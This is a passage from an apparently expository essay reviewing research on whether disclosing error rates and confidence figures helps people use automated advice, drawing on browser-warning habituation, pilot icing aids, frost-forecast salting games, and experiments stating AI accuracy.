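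For a more direct measure, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track brain activity in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five days with fMRI and an eye tracker. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed at each showing, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. Within a day,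 the number of points fell about a third more slowly for the warnings that changed than for those that stayed the same.

To see whether this affected behaviour, the same researchers ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an online store. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed what the app could do. The students were told to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and they had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw about five warnings a day, about a third of them for apps they were supposed to reject. At the start, students rejected 87% of these risky apps, whether their warnings always looked the same or kept changing. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

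Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning would have learned that doing so was harmless. But this was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that changing a warning's appearance helps.

People can habituate to a warning before they first see it if it resembles messages they routinely dismiss. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 routine messages about their performance. When the warning resembled those messages, the share who clicked through rose from about 25% to 46% for one type of warning and to 39% for another, although the second result was borderline. The share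 did not detectably increase for two warnings that looked different from the routine messages.

Browser makers therefore try to warn people rarely. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before opening a public site without a secure connection. Warning people every time would have interrupted about one page visit in 50, which they considered too many. They decided not to repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly, and in a trial the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

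### A notice about AI errors has no safe way out

A chatbot's standing notice is a passive warning that never changes. It also resembles the small print people skip every day, so new users may ignore it from the start. The browser research suggests that people will soon stop noticing it, and experiments with real chatbot notices can test this.

Changing the appearance of a chatbot's standing notice might regain users' attention, but they would learn little from reading it. A browser warning concerns one page, and most pages have none, so users learn something from whether one appears. But if a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a user treats its standing notice as an alarm about each answer, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false, even if the notice states the exact error rate.

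A browser warning also gives people an easy way to act on it, since they can press a button and be safe. Someone who reads that an AI is wrong 5% of the time can discard an answer that is probably right or find a way to check it. Google's engineers raised compliance by making the safe choice the easiest one, but a provider that only discloses an error rate doesn't offer such a choice.

Interrupting people before every answer would therefore be a poor remedy. They would notice the warning at first, but obeying it could leave them worse off. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, checking every answer cost twice as much as accepting the errors. An interruption makes more sense just before a step such as filing a legal document, when an error would do enough harm to justify checking everything.

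### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Some legal scholars think disclosure fails almost everywhere. The best-known critics are Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who published *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* in 2010. In the 2011 version of the article, they blame the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that have to comply, and people's limited ability to use what they receive. They also argue that disclosure often harms the people it is supposed to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

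The browser evidence doesn't support such a sweeping claim, since most people heeded most of the warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied. But those warnings are very different from the long terms and conditions that Ben-Shahar has in mind, and an AI's error notice is more like those terms than like a browser warning. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that critics of mandatory disclosure overreach and ignore many cases in which it does seem to work.

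Disclosure can also work without changing what customers do. A company that has to publish an unflattering figure has a reason to improve it, because journalists, regulators and competitors may read it even if customers don't. Publishing an AI's error rate could have this effect if every provider had to measure it in the same way. A notice that the system "can make mistakes" gives providers no such incentive, because a provider that cut its errors from 30% to 1% would still have to display the same sentence.

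## Aircraft icing alerts and frost forecasts: uncertainty attached to each case

A browser warning concerns a single page but doesn't show how likely the danger is. Pilots in a flight simulator and students playing road managers were given figures for that likelihood, which changed from case to case. The results are some of the best evidence that people can use a stated uncertainty, and they also show where such figures stop helping.

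### Advice about ice

Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tail stall, meaning they stop producing the lift that keeps the aircraft under control. The pilot has to work out quickly which has stalled, because lowering the nose helps with a stalled wing but makes a stalled tail worse. An aid that identifies the problem can help the pilot recover, but a wrong identification can lead the pilot to make the stall worse.

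An early experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, measured how icing displays can help and harm pilots. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands for handling it. Each flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

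McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, suspected that pilots misjudge when to trust a decision aid partly because they usually know only its overall reliability. They had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and recommend a response. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that 15 of the pilots knew only that the aid was right 70% of the time. The other 15 had a line graph of the aid's confidence (its estimated probability of being right) for the current approach and the four before it.

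The pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task as those with the graph. They were also more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, particularly when they were busy. The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. At the end, they also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the researchers had told the other group that figure.

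An example with invented numbers shows why the graph could help. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses. The aid has high confidence in two-thirds of cases and is right in 90% of them. In the rest, its confidence is low and it is right in 30%. A pilot who knows only its overall accuracy, which is 70%, should follow it every time and will be right as often as it is. If the pilot can also see the aid's confidence, they should choose the other diagnosis whenever that confidence is low, and will be right 83% of the time.

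Both groups had some information about reliability, so the study can't show whether the 70% figure was better than no information. It also leaves open whether the graph distracted pilots from other tasks. A piece of equipment failed once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph was no extra burden, but Price points out that the test couldn't reveal a difference between the groups because everyone failed it.

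### The chance of frost tonight

The road-salting experiments had many more participants and a clear standard for a good decision. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes a series of them from his doctoral work with Susan Joslyn. The first matches the design of an experiment that Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012.

Students at the University of Washington managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 simulated winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature failed to stay above freezing, they faced a $6,000 penalty. They then learned what the temperature had been.

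Salting follows the same rule as checking an AI's answer, so it is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above $1,000 ÷ $6,000, or about 17%.

One group saw only the temperature, such as 35°F. A second group also saw a percentage, such as a 20% chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance written as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth saw the temperature and advice from a decision aid, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. For half of the nights, LeClerc doubled the spread of the actual temperatures around the forecasts, so that the forecasts were off by an average of 6.5°F instead of 3.3°F.

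The table gives the results for people who had the more accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is how far their decisions fell short of the best policy. It is calculated from the chance of freezing each night, so luck doesn't affect it.

| What participants saw | Extra cost per night, more accurate forecasts | Extra cost per night, less accurate forecasts | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
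| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both ways of stating the chance of frost improved decisions, with no measurable difference between them. People who saw the chance salted on 16% of nights when it was below 17%, and on 77% of nights when it was above. The other two groups together salted on 26% and 70%, respectively. People who saw the chance therefore salted less when salt was a waste of money and more when it was needed, whereas a general warning about the forecasts might have made them salt more on all nights.

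Showing people the chance of freezing also helped when forecasts were less accurate. A forecast of 35°F that may be several degrees off leaves a larger chance of freezing than a precise one, so people should salt more often as forecasts get worse. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice under both kinds of forecast, people who saw the chance of freezing salted on 64% of nights with the more accurate forecasts and 72% with the less accurate ones. Among people who didn't see it, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. They had evidently noticed that the forecasts were poor and responded by disregarding them, when they should have salted more.

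### Trust after a run of bad forecasts

Seeing the chance of freezing raised people's trust in the forecasts, perhaps because a forecast of 35°F with a 20% chance of freezing doesn't look wrong when the temperature falls to 31°F. LeClerc describes the stated chance as a sort of insulation against distrust, but the evidence is weaker than that description suggests. When the forecasts got worse, the quality of decisions held up better among people who saw the chance, but their trust did not fall measurably less than other people's, although it remained higher throughout.

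People who received the less accurate forecasts first did not show even that benefit. Among these 134 participants, the four groups' decisions did not differ measurably during the bad forecasts or after them. Once the forecasts improved, these participants rated their trust at 2.36 on average, while people who had started with the good forecasts rated theirs at 2.86. Similarly, if an AI's first few answers are wrong, a user may take little notice of its later statements about uncertainty, however accurate they are.

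### A 20% chance seems small

People who saw the chance of freezing did worse than the others on nights when it was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, because they salted less often. When LeClerc asked participants about their strategies, only two of the 155 who saw a percentage or a number of days mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those who reported a cut-off said they began to salt, on average, at about 31% if they saw percentages and 27 days out of 100 if they saw days, instead of at 17%.

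People probably have the same problem with AI advice. If an error would cost ten times as much as a check, an answer with a 15% chance of being wrong is worth checking, but a person who reads "85% confident" may feel safe. Even with an accurate figure for the case in hand, people still have to work out what level of risk should make them act, and few of these students did.

The way the students were paid may have encouraged them to take risks. LeClerc gave them $1 for each $1,000 they had left above $24,000 at the end of the game, and someone who salted every night would finish with exactly $24,000 and earn nothing. They could only make money by taking some risks, and they lost none of their own money if the risks went badly. Every group was paid this way, so the payment doesn't explain why people who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall, but it is a reason to be careful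 about inferring how reckless people would be with real roads.

### Good advice that people ignored

The decision aid's recommendations followed the best policy exactly, so anyone who obeyed them would have had no extra cost. Yet people who received them did not do measurably better than people who saw only the temperature. On average, they followed the advice for three nights and then gave up.

They had an understandable reason to stop. During the 60 nights of more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and on 25 of those nights the roads would not have frozen. The recommendations were still right, because salting 42 times cost $42,000, while leaving the roads unsalted on the 17 freezing nights would have cost $102,000 in penalties. But a person who had just paid for salt on a mild night could not see this.

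In a second experiment, LeClerc tried explaining the advice. Some participants read how the aid arrived at its 17% threshold, and others read that unnecessary salting would pay off in the long run, with a comparison to tossing a coin. Neither explanation measurably improved their decisions or their trust. In a third experiment, he gave participants both the advice and the chance of freezing. The average cost per night was $1,034 when the chance was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a number of days, compared with $1,121 for people who saw only the temperature.

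Forecasters who worry about false alarms can also issue fewer warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports LeClerc's test of this approach. The analysis covers 354 students over 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile at a 20% chance of freezing. The aid recommended salting once the chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of each group also saw the chance itself.

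| Aid recommends salt from | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights with no recommendation | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 of 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 of 18 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 of 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 of 18 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced the cost by $16 a night, which could have been due to chance, and had no measurable effect on trust or on how often people followed the advice. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also telling people the chance of freezing saved $59. It also made people more likely to follow the advice and raised their average trust from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though this rise was statistically borderline.

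False alarms can still be harmful. People did worst with the aid that raised the most, and more than half of the recommendations were false even at the most cautious setting, so the experiment didn't test an aid that was usually right. In the table, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% cut the false alarms from 29 to 8 but left nine more freezing nights without a warning. Adding the chance of freezing to each warning left no additional freezing nights without one, and it let people see that a warning at 22% was much weaker than one at 50%.

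### What made these figures useful

In the first experiment, while the forecasts were fairly accurate, the nightly chance of freezing ranged from 10% to 51%. It was below the 17% threshold on 18 of the 60 nights, so a person who knew the chance could save money by not salting on those nights.

But the saving was small. The chance of freezing averaged about 25% over those nights, so someone who knew only this overall rate should have salted every night, at $1,000 a night. The best possible use of the nightly figures cost $924 a night. With the less accurate forecasts, the chance was at least 26% every night, so the best policy was always to salt, and the nightly figures were no more useful than the overall rate. People who saw the nightly chance still did worse than if they had salted every night, by about $14 a night with the more accurate forecasts and by $320 to $355 a night with the less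 accurate ones.

These experiments show that a figure for each night is better than no figure, but LeClerc did not give any group the overall rate, so they can't show that it is better than one figure for the whole winter. The icing study did make that comparison, so it matters more for deciding how to disclose an AI's errors, even though it had only 30 participants.

A figure also has to be informative, so that high and low values go with different risks. LeClerc ensured this by generating the temperatures from the stated chances of freezing. When the stated chance was between 10% and 16%, for example, it froze on about 11% of nights. Price describes a similar study by Spain and Bliss (2009), in which people looked for targets with an aid whose confidence that a target was present was 75%, 50% or 25%. At each confidence level, a target was present in exactly that percentage of trials, and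 people followed the aid more when its confidence was 75%.

Price warns that confidence may not match accuracy outside the laboratory. A satellite navigation system with a weak signal and old maps should have low confidence, but the route it recommends may still be the best one. The confidence figures of machine-learning models may also not match their accuracy, since nobody can set the right answers to fit those figures.

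The figures were easier to use because they were available when people had to decide. The students saw the chance of freezing next to the temperature just before choosing, and the pilots could look at the graph while dealing with the ice. Neither group had to remember a statistic from the instructions and work out whether it applied.

The students and pilots also had another option if the figure was bad. A student could buy salt, which always prevented the penalty, and a pilot could switch to the other response and feel whether the aircraft recovered. A person who learns that an AI is only 60% sure of an answer may have no such alternative if she can't check the answer and her own guess would be no better.

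Price's own experiment suggests that confidence displays don't always work. Her participants chose prescription drug plans using an aid that recommended one. She compared several ways of displaying the aid's confidence, including facial expressions, with no display. She found no difference in trust or performance, and doubted whether people were using the displays at all. The difficulty of the task may be one reason. Comparing plans with many features already takes a lot of attention, whereas the road managers had only two numbers to look at. Price argues that people whose attention is already taken up can't make use of more information.

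### When an overall figure made a difference

In some research on automation, people did respond to an aid's overall reliability. Price summarises earlier findings that people rely more on an aid when told it is right more than 70% of the time, and tend to distrust it and do the task themselves when told it is right less than 60% of the time. This is roughly what they should do if their own accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

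Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting at their own side. The device sends a signal to a target and identifies the target as friendly if its transponder replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four people used a simulated version whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. As the reliability changed, the people who had been told adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than the others did.

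This result is consistent with the idea that an overall figure mainly helps people decide how often to follow an aid. How readily people should have shot depended on the device's reliability, and people who didn't know the reliability had to guess it from experience. The figure also changed when the reliability changed, and people knew when to apply it because the uncertainty was concentrated in one kind of report. An AI's published error rate usually lacks both advantages because the provider states it once for every kind of answer.

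The wording of an overall figure also had some effect on how people used an aid in *Effects of Attribute and Goal Framing on Automation Reliance and Compliance* (Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan, 2005), which compared the descriptions "80% correct" and "20% incorrect". The two descriptions are equivalent, so a person who follows the aid less after reading the second has learned nothing about which of its recommendations to reject.

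## Experiments that state an AI's accuracy

A clean way to test the effect of stating an AI's accuracy is to tell people different figures for an AI that gives them all the same advice. If people told one figure then follow the advice more than people told another, the figure must be the reason. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran this test in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, and later researchers have built on it.

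### Predicting second dates

The 1,994 participants predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read one person's age, field of study, preferences and rating of the date, then guessed whether that person would want to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. About a fifth learned nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that its accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and they saw this figure again with every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on 500 other daters but made identical predictions about the 40 dates.

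When participants disagreed with the model, those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who had read that it was 60% or 70% accurate, or who had read no figure. Within each group, the exact figure made almost no measurable difference. Telling people that a model is right 60% of the time therefore had about the same effect as telling them nothing, perhaps because they had already assumed a similar accuracy.

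Stating the model's accuracy had a modest effect. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people given no accuracy figure switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements and ended up agreeing with it on about 75% of dates. People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it on about 80%. Yin and colleagues calculated that the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched.

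The stated accuracy could have had a small effect even if people used it correctly. Of the roughly 400 people who read that the model was 60% accurate, only about 160 scored higher than 60% themselves on the first 20 dates. If people can't tell which of their own answers are good, then by the rule from the first section, the other 240 or so should have deferred to the model whichever figure they read. The main problem was that everyone switched to the model's answers too seldom. The model was right on 80% of the dates, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well on the first 20, so nearly all of them would have done better by taking all of its answers than by keeping all of their own.

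Carelessness doesn't explain this reluctance well. Some participants received a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 on top of a flat payment of $1.50, and they followed the model no more or less than those without the bonus.

### A second percentage

Halfway through, participants saw their own score for the first 20 dates and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the next 20 dates, the stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching. Its effect was still statistically clear, although He and colleagues describe it as cancelled out.

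In a second experiment, 757 people read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then saw feedback on how it had done on 20 dates. When the feedback showed that the model had been right on all 20, people who had read 90% still switched more often than people who had read 60%. When it had been right on only 55%, the two groups no longer differed measurably.

In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half but gave everyone the same predictions in the second. Its first-half score strongly affected how often people switched afterwards, whether they had first read that its accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how often people switched, even among those who had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the previous one because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

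People were partly right to let the new score replace the published figure. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence that the 90% was too high. But it will get 11 or fewer right in less than one in a thousand sets of 20, so someone who has read 90% and then sees 55% should conclude that the published figure doesn't apply to these cases.

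In the first experiment, people in all ten groups agreed with the model more after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. The rise in switching was not statistically significant in three of the four groups given those high figures, but there was no sign that seeing a lower score than they had been told made people follow the model less.

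### Explaining 75% with weather forecasts and French trains

People might make little use of a stated accuracy because a percentage means little to them. To test this, He and colleagues compared an AI's accuracy to familiar things. They asked 281 people to accept or reject ten loan applications based on twelve facts, such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again, earning a bonus of 10 pence for each correct decision.

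One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure and a statement that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains. The AI was in fact right on seven of the ten applications.

| What participants saw | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
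| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75%" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75%" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies measurably changed how often people followed the AI or how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice. The analogies did make people's final decisions less accurate. He and colleagues suggest that comparing the AI to something fallible made relying on it seem riskier than it was. One participant wrote that weather can be unpredictable and that the analogy helped in deciding whether to take the advice. But this explanation came after the results, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that people followed the AI about as often with an analogy as without one.

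The analogies seemed to help some people understand the system. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding at about 3.3 or 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 or 3.0 among those who knew little about it. But overall, the group that saw analogies reported no better understanding than the other two groups, and participants weren't tested on what the percentage meant. Of the 57 people who disliked the analogies, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without one.

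In a follow-up, 248 people made decisions with all three analogies in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts (5.1 out of 6) than with French trains (1.7), but they relied on the AI about as much with each analogy. The follow-up had no group without analogies, so it couldn't test whether using an analogy is better than using none.

There are two plausible reasons why the loan experiment found no effect from the 75% figure. First, people in the speed-dating experiment who had read 60% or 70% behaved like people who had read no figure, and 75% is closer to those figures than to 90%, as He and colleagues point out. Second, their sample was only large enough to reliably detect an effect about as big as the one Yin and colleagues found across their whole range of figures. Adding a single middling figure would probably have a smaller effect, which could easily have gone undetected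 in the loan experiment.

### An inflated view of one's own ability

In a pilot study, 20 participants made similar loan decisions without advice and got only 43% right. That is worse than tossing a coin, partly because the researchers had included some difficult cases. In the main experiment, people still overruled the AI in about six out of ten disagreements.

He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their skill at judging loans, and connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. Someone who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time. Explaining the 75% more clearly will not change her mind, because her mistake is about her own accuracy.

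This is an inference, because the researchers never asked participants how many of their own decisions they thought were right. The researchers also point out that people who considered themselves good with numbers tended to rely on the AI less, as overconfident people would, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' general willingness to trust automated systems better predicted how often they followed the AI, and that willingness could vary for reasons unrelated to their opinion of their own skill.

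### When the same figure has different effects

A stated accuracy may also matter less when people expect to justify their decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on a business loan application. Participants then received an estimate from an estate agent or an algorithm and could revise their own. Some were also told the accuracy rate of the source, which was high but imperfect. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice.

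Stating the accuracy rate made people rely more on the estate agent, both when deciding whether to sell and when filling in the loan application. It also made them rely more on the algorithm when deciding whether to sell, but this effect was weaker for the loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect someone to review their work examine the evidence more critically, and that they are harsher on algorithms than on people for being imperfect. They can see from a figure such as 90% that the algorithm is good but also that it makes mistakes.

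A simpler explanation may be that a good accuracy rate adds little when people already have another reason to use the algorithm. When participants had no accuracy rate, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale, apparently because they thought it would look objective.

### How a stated 90% can count as 81%

People may also understand a percentage perfectly well but give it too little weight when they choose. In experiments with gambles, people often act as if likely outcomes were less likely than they are, and unlikely outcomes more likely. Economists describe this with a probability weighting function, which converts a stated probability *p* into the weight *w*(*p*) that it receives in a decision. A common version, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced, is

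w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion. If γ is 1, people give every probability its proper weight. The further γ falls below 1, the more they underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) fitted a value of 0.751 to people's choices. For a stated probability of 90%, 0.9^0.751 is 0.924 and 0.1^0.751 is 0.177. Their sum is 1.101, which becomes 1.137 when raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.751. Dividing 0.924 by 1.137 gives a weight of about 81%.

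| Stated accuracy | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 88% |

If people treat an AI's accuracy in this way, they will rely too little on very accurate systems, whereas the usual worry is that people rely too much on AI advice. Suppose someone is 85% sure of her own answer and the AI is right 90% of the time. She should take the AI's answer, but she will keep her own if she treats the AI as only 81% accurate.

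This works only if she gives her own 85% its full weight. If she distorted both figures, hers would shrink to about 76%, and she would still choose the AI because the function always gives a higher probability more weight. People might well treat the two differently, since they are told an AI's accuracy as a number but usually experience their own confidence as a feeling, though the gambles can't show whether they do.

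The distortion could also affect decisions about checking, because it gives a 5% risk of error a weight of almost 10%. In the first section's example, checking was worthwhile above a risk of 10%, so someone with this distortion would almost decide to check every answer when she should check none. People who read about rare outcomes instead of experiencing them also gave those outcomes too much weight.

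For probabilities below about 40%, the distortion goes the other way. A 20% chance of being right counts as 25%, so people would give a very poor system slightly more credit than it deserves. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to software that offers suggestions or corrects user input, and reported evidence that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, also found both errors, but its explanations for underuse include opaque systems, a wish for autonomy and distrust of institutions. People may therefore underuse a good system for reasons other than a distorted probability.

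The value of 0.751 is uncertain. It comes from only 20 students, and their tasks were gambles, with no advice to read or compare with their own answers.

### Told 76%, right half the time

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, told 27 master's students that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of patterns with one panel missing, and earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation.

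Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answers. The explanations made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The 26-percentage-point gap between the students' score and the AI's 76% is not a reliable measure of what the students lost by trusting themselves instead of copying the AI. The 76% was a rough blend of two systems' results. One system had been right on 87.9% of a standard set of puzzles, and the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had solved 10 of 16. The researchers also favoured difficult puzzles, and they ended each half of the session once a student's first answers had differed from the AI's four times. The students therefore spent much of their time on puzzles where they and the AI disagreed.

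The paper analyses 206 such disagreements, and its percentages imply these counts:

| The AI's answer | Disagreements | Student right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 108 | 70 |
| Wrong | 98 | 33 |
| Total | 206 | 103 |

The AI was right in only 52% of these cases. The students missed 38 correct answers that the AI had offered, but they got 33 puzzles right when the AI was wrong. Copying the AI every time would have given them 108 correct answers instead of 103, so their independence did them very little harm overall.

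Anyone who assumed the 76% applied to these disagreements would have expected the AI to be right far more often than it was. The students couldn't have known that it was less accurate here, and they may have resisted its advice for bad reasons that happened to do little harm. The study also can't show whether the figure influenced them, because they all saw it.

In two other experiments, Cohen and colleagues had the AI answer exactly six of each person's ten questions correctly, which makes the comparison with copying it fairer. Twenty people who saw only the AI's answers scored 53.5% on the visual puzzles, compared with 24.6% for people working alone. Another 20 scored 48.5% on questions from the US law-school admission test. Everyone would have scored 60% by always copying the AI, so sometimes overruling it lowered their scores by about 7 points on the puzzles and 12 on the law-school questions.

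When the 27 students disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they were least sure of their own first answer and 36% of the time if they were most sure. Relying on their confidence this way would be sensible if it reliably distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. But before seeing the AI's answers, they rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average and were right on only 37% of puzzles. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't measure it, because a rating of 3.66 can't be converted into a probability.

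### Telling the explanations apart

Distorted probabilities can account for only a small part of the under-reliance in these experiments. People who distort probabilities this way would treat a 90% accurate model as 81% accurate, which is still better than nearly all the speed-dating participants did on their own. In the loan experiment, they would treat 75% as 66%, well above the 43% that people achieved alone. In both cases, someone who knew their own accuracy would still have deferred to the AI. The direct evidence for distorted probabilities comes from choices between gambles.

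The distortion also does not explain why people followed the speed-dating model more after the feedback. Under the distortion, people who first read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 80% would have lowered the weight they gave its accuracy from about 81% to 71%, and followed it less.

Overconfidence can explain that result. The feedback screen gave these people bad news about the model, but it also showed most of them that they had scored even lower. Yin and colleagues compared several ways people might have updated their trust, and the best fit to the data was that people compared their own score with the model's observed score. The increase also appeared among people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below 80%, although not every part was statistically significant. If these people had compared themselves with the stated accuracy, they should have followed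 the model less.

There was one exception. Among people who had read 90% and then saw the model score 55%, those who had scored even lower themselves did not measurably increase their reliance. The gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have made them doubt the model altogether. It is also possible that people who read 90% never believed it and were pleasantly surprised by a score of 80%.

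The speed-dating experiments are also the only ones here that test whether experience with an AI overrides its stated accuracy. The stated accuracy mattered much less once people had seen how the model performed, and in the third experiment the model's first-half score changed how people treated identical predictions later. But participants never learned whether any particular prediction was right. They received another summary figure, for dates they had just considered themselves. The result shows that a recent score on familiar cases can outweigh an older one from elsewhere, but not what happens when people gradually notice an AI's errors for themselves.

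Yin and colleagues always showed people the model's score and their own together, so the researchers couldn't tell how much each score contributed to the change. A further experiment could show some people only the model's score and others only their own. If overconfidence is the main obstacle, people who see only their own disappointing score should start following the AI more.

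## Three disclosures that did change behaviour

In the speed-dating and loan experiments, the AI was more accurate than most of the people it advised, so most of them had reason to take its advice whichever accuracy figure they read. A stated accuracy should matter more when the AI is less accurate than its user, or when the user can pick a different system. Three studies created these conditions, and in each, disclosure changed how at least some people behaved.

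### An adviser that was usually wrong

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television game show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, such as a famous mountaineer. The real one has to answer questions truthfully, while the other two may lie. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and chose whether to submit it or their own. They earned $3 if their final answer for a randomly chosen transcript was right.

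The AI's guesses came from a system based on GPT-4, which was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. By selecting which transcripts people read, the researchers created advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. They told about half of the participants their adviser's accuracy, as a count and a percentage, before they chose, and told the others nothing about it. In the table, "switched" is the share of all transcripts on which someone gave up their own guess for a different one from the AI.

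| AI's accuracy | Did people know it? | Own first guesses right | Switched | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. With the 20%-accurate adviser, this made them less accurate than they had been on their own. People who knew they had that adviser switched less and lost almost no accuracy.

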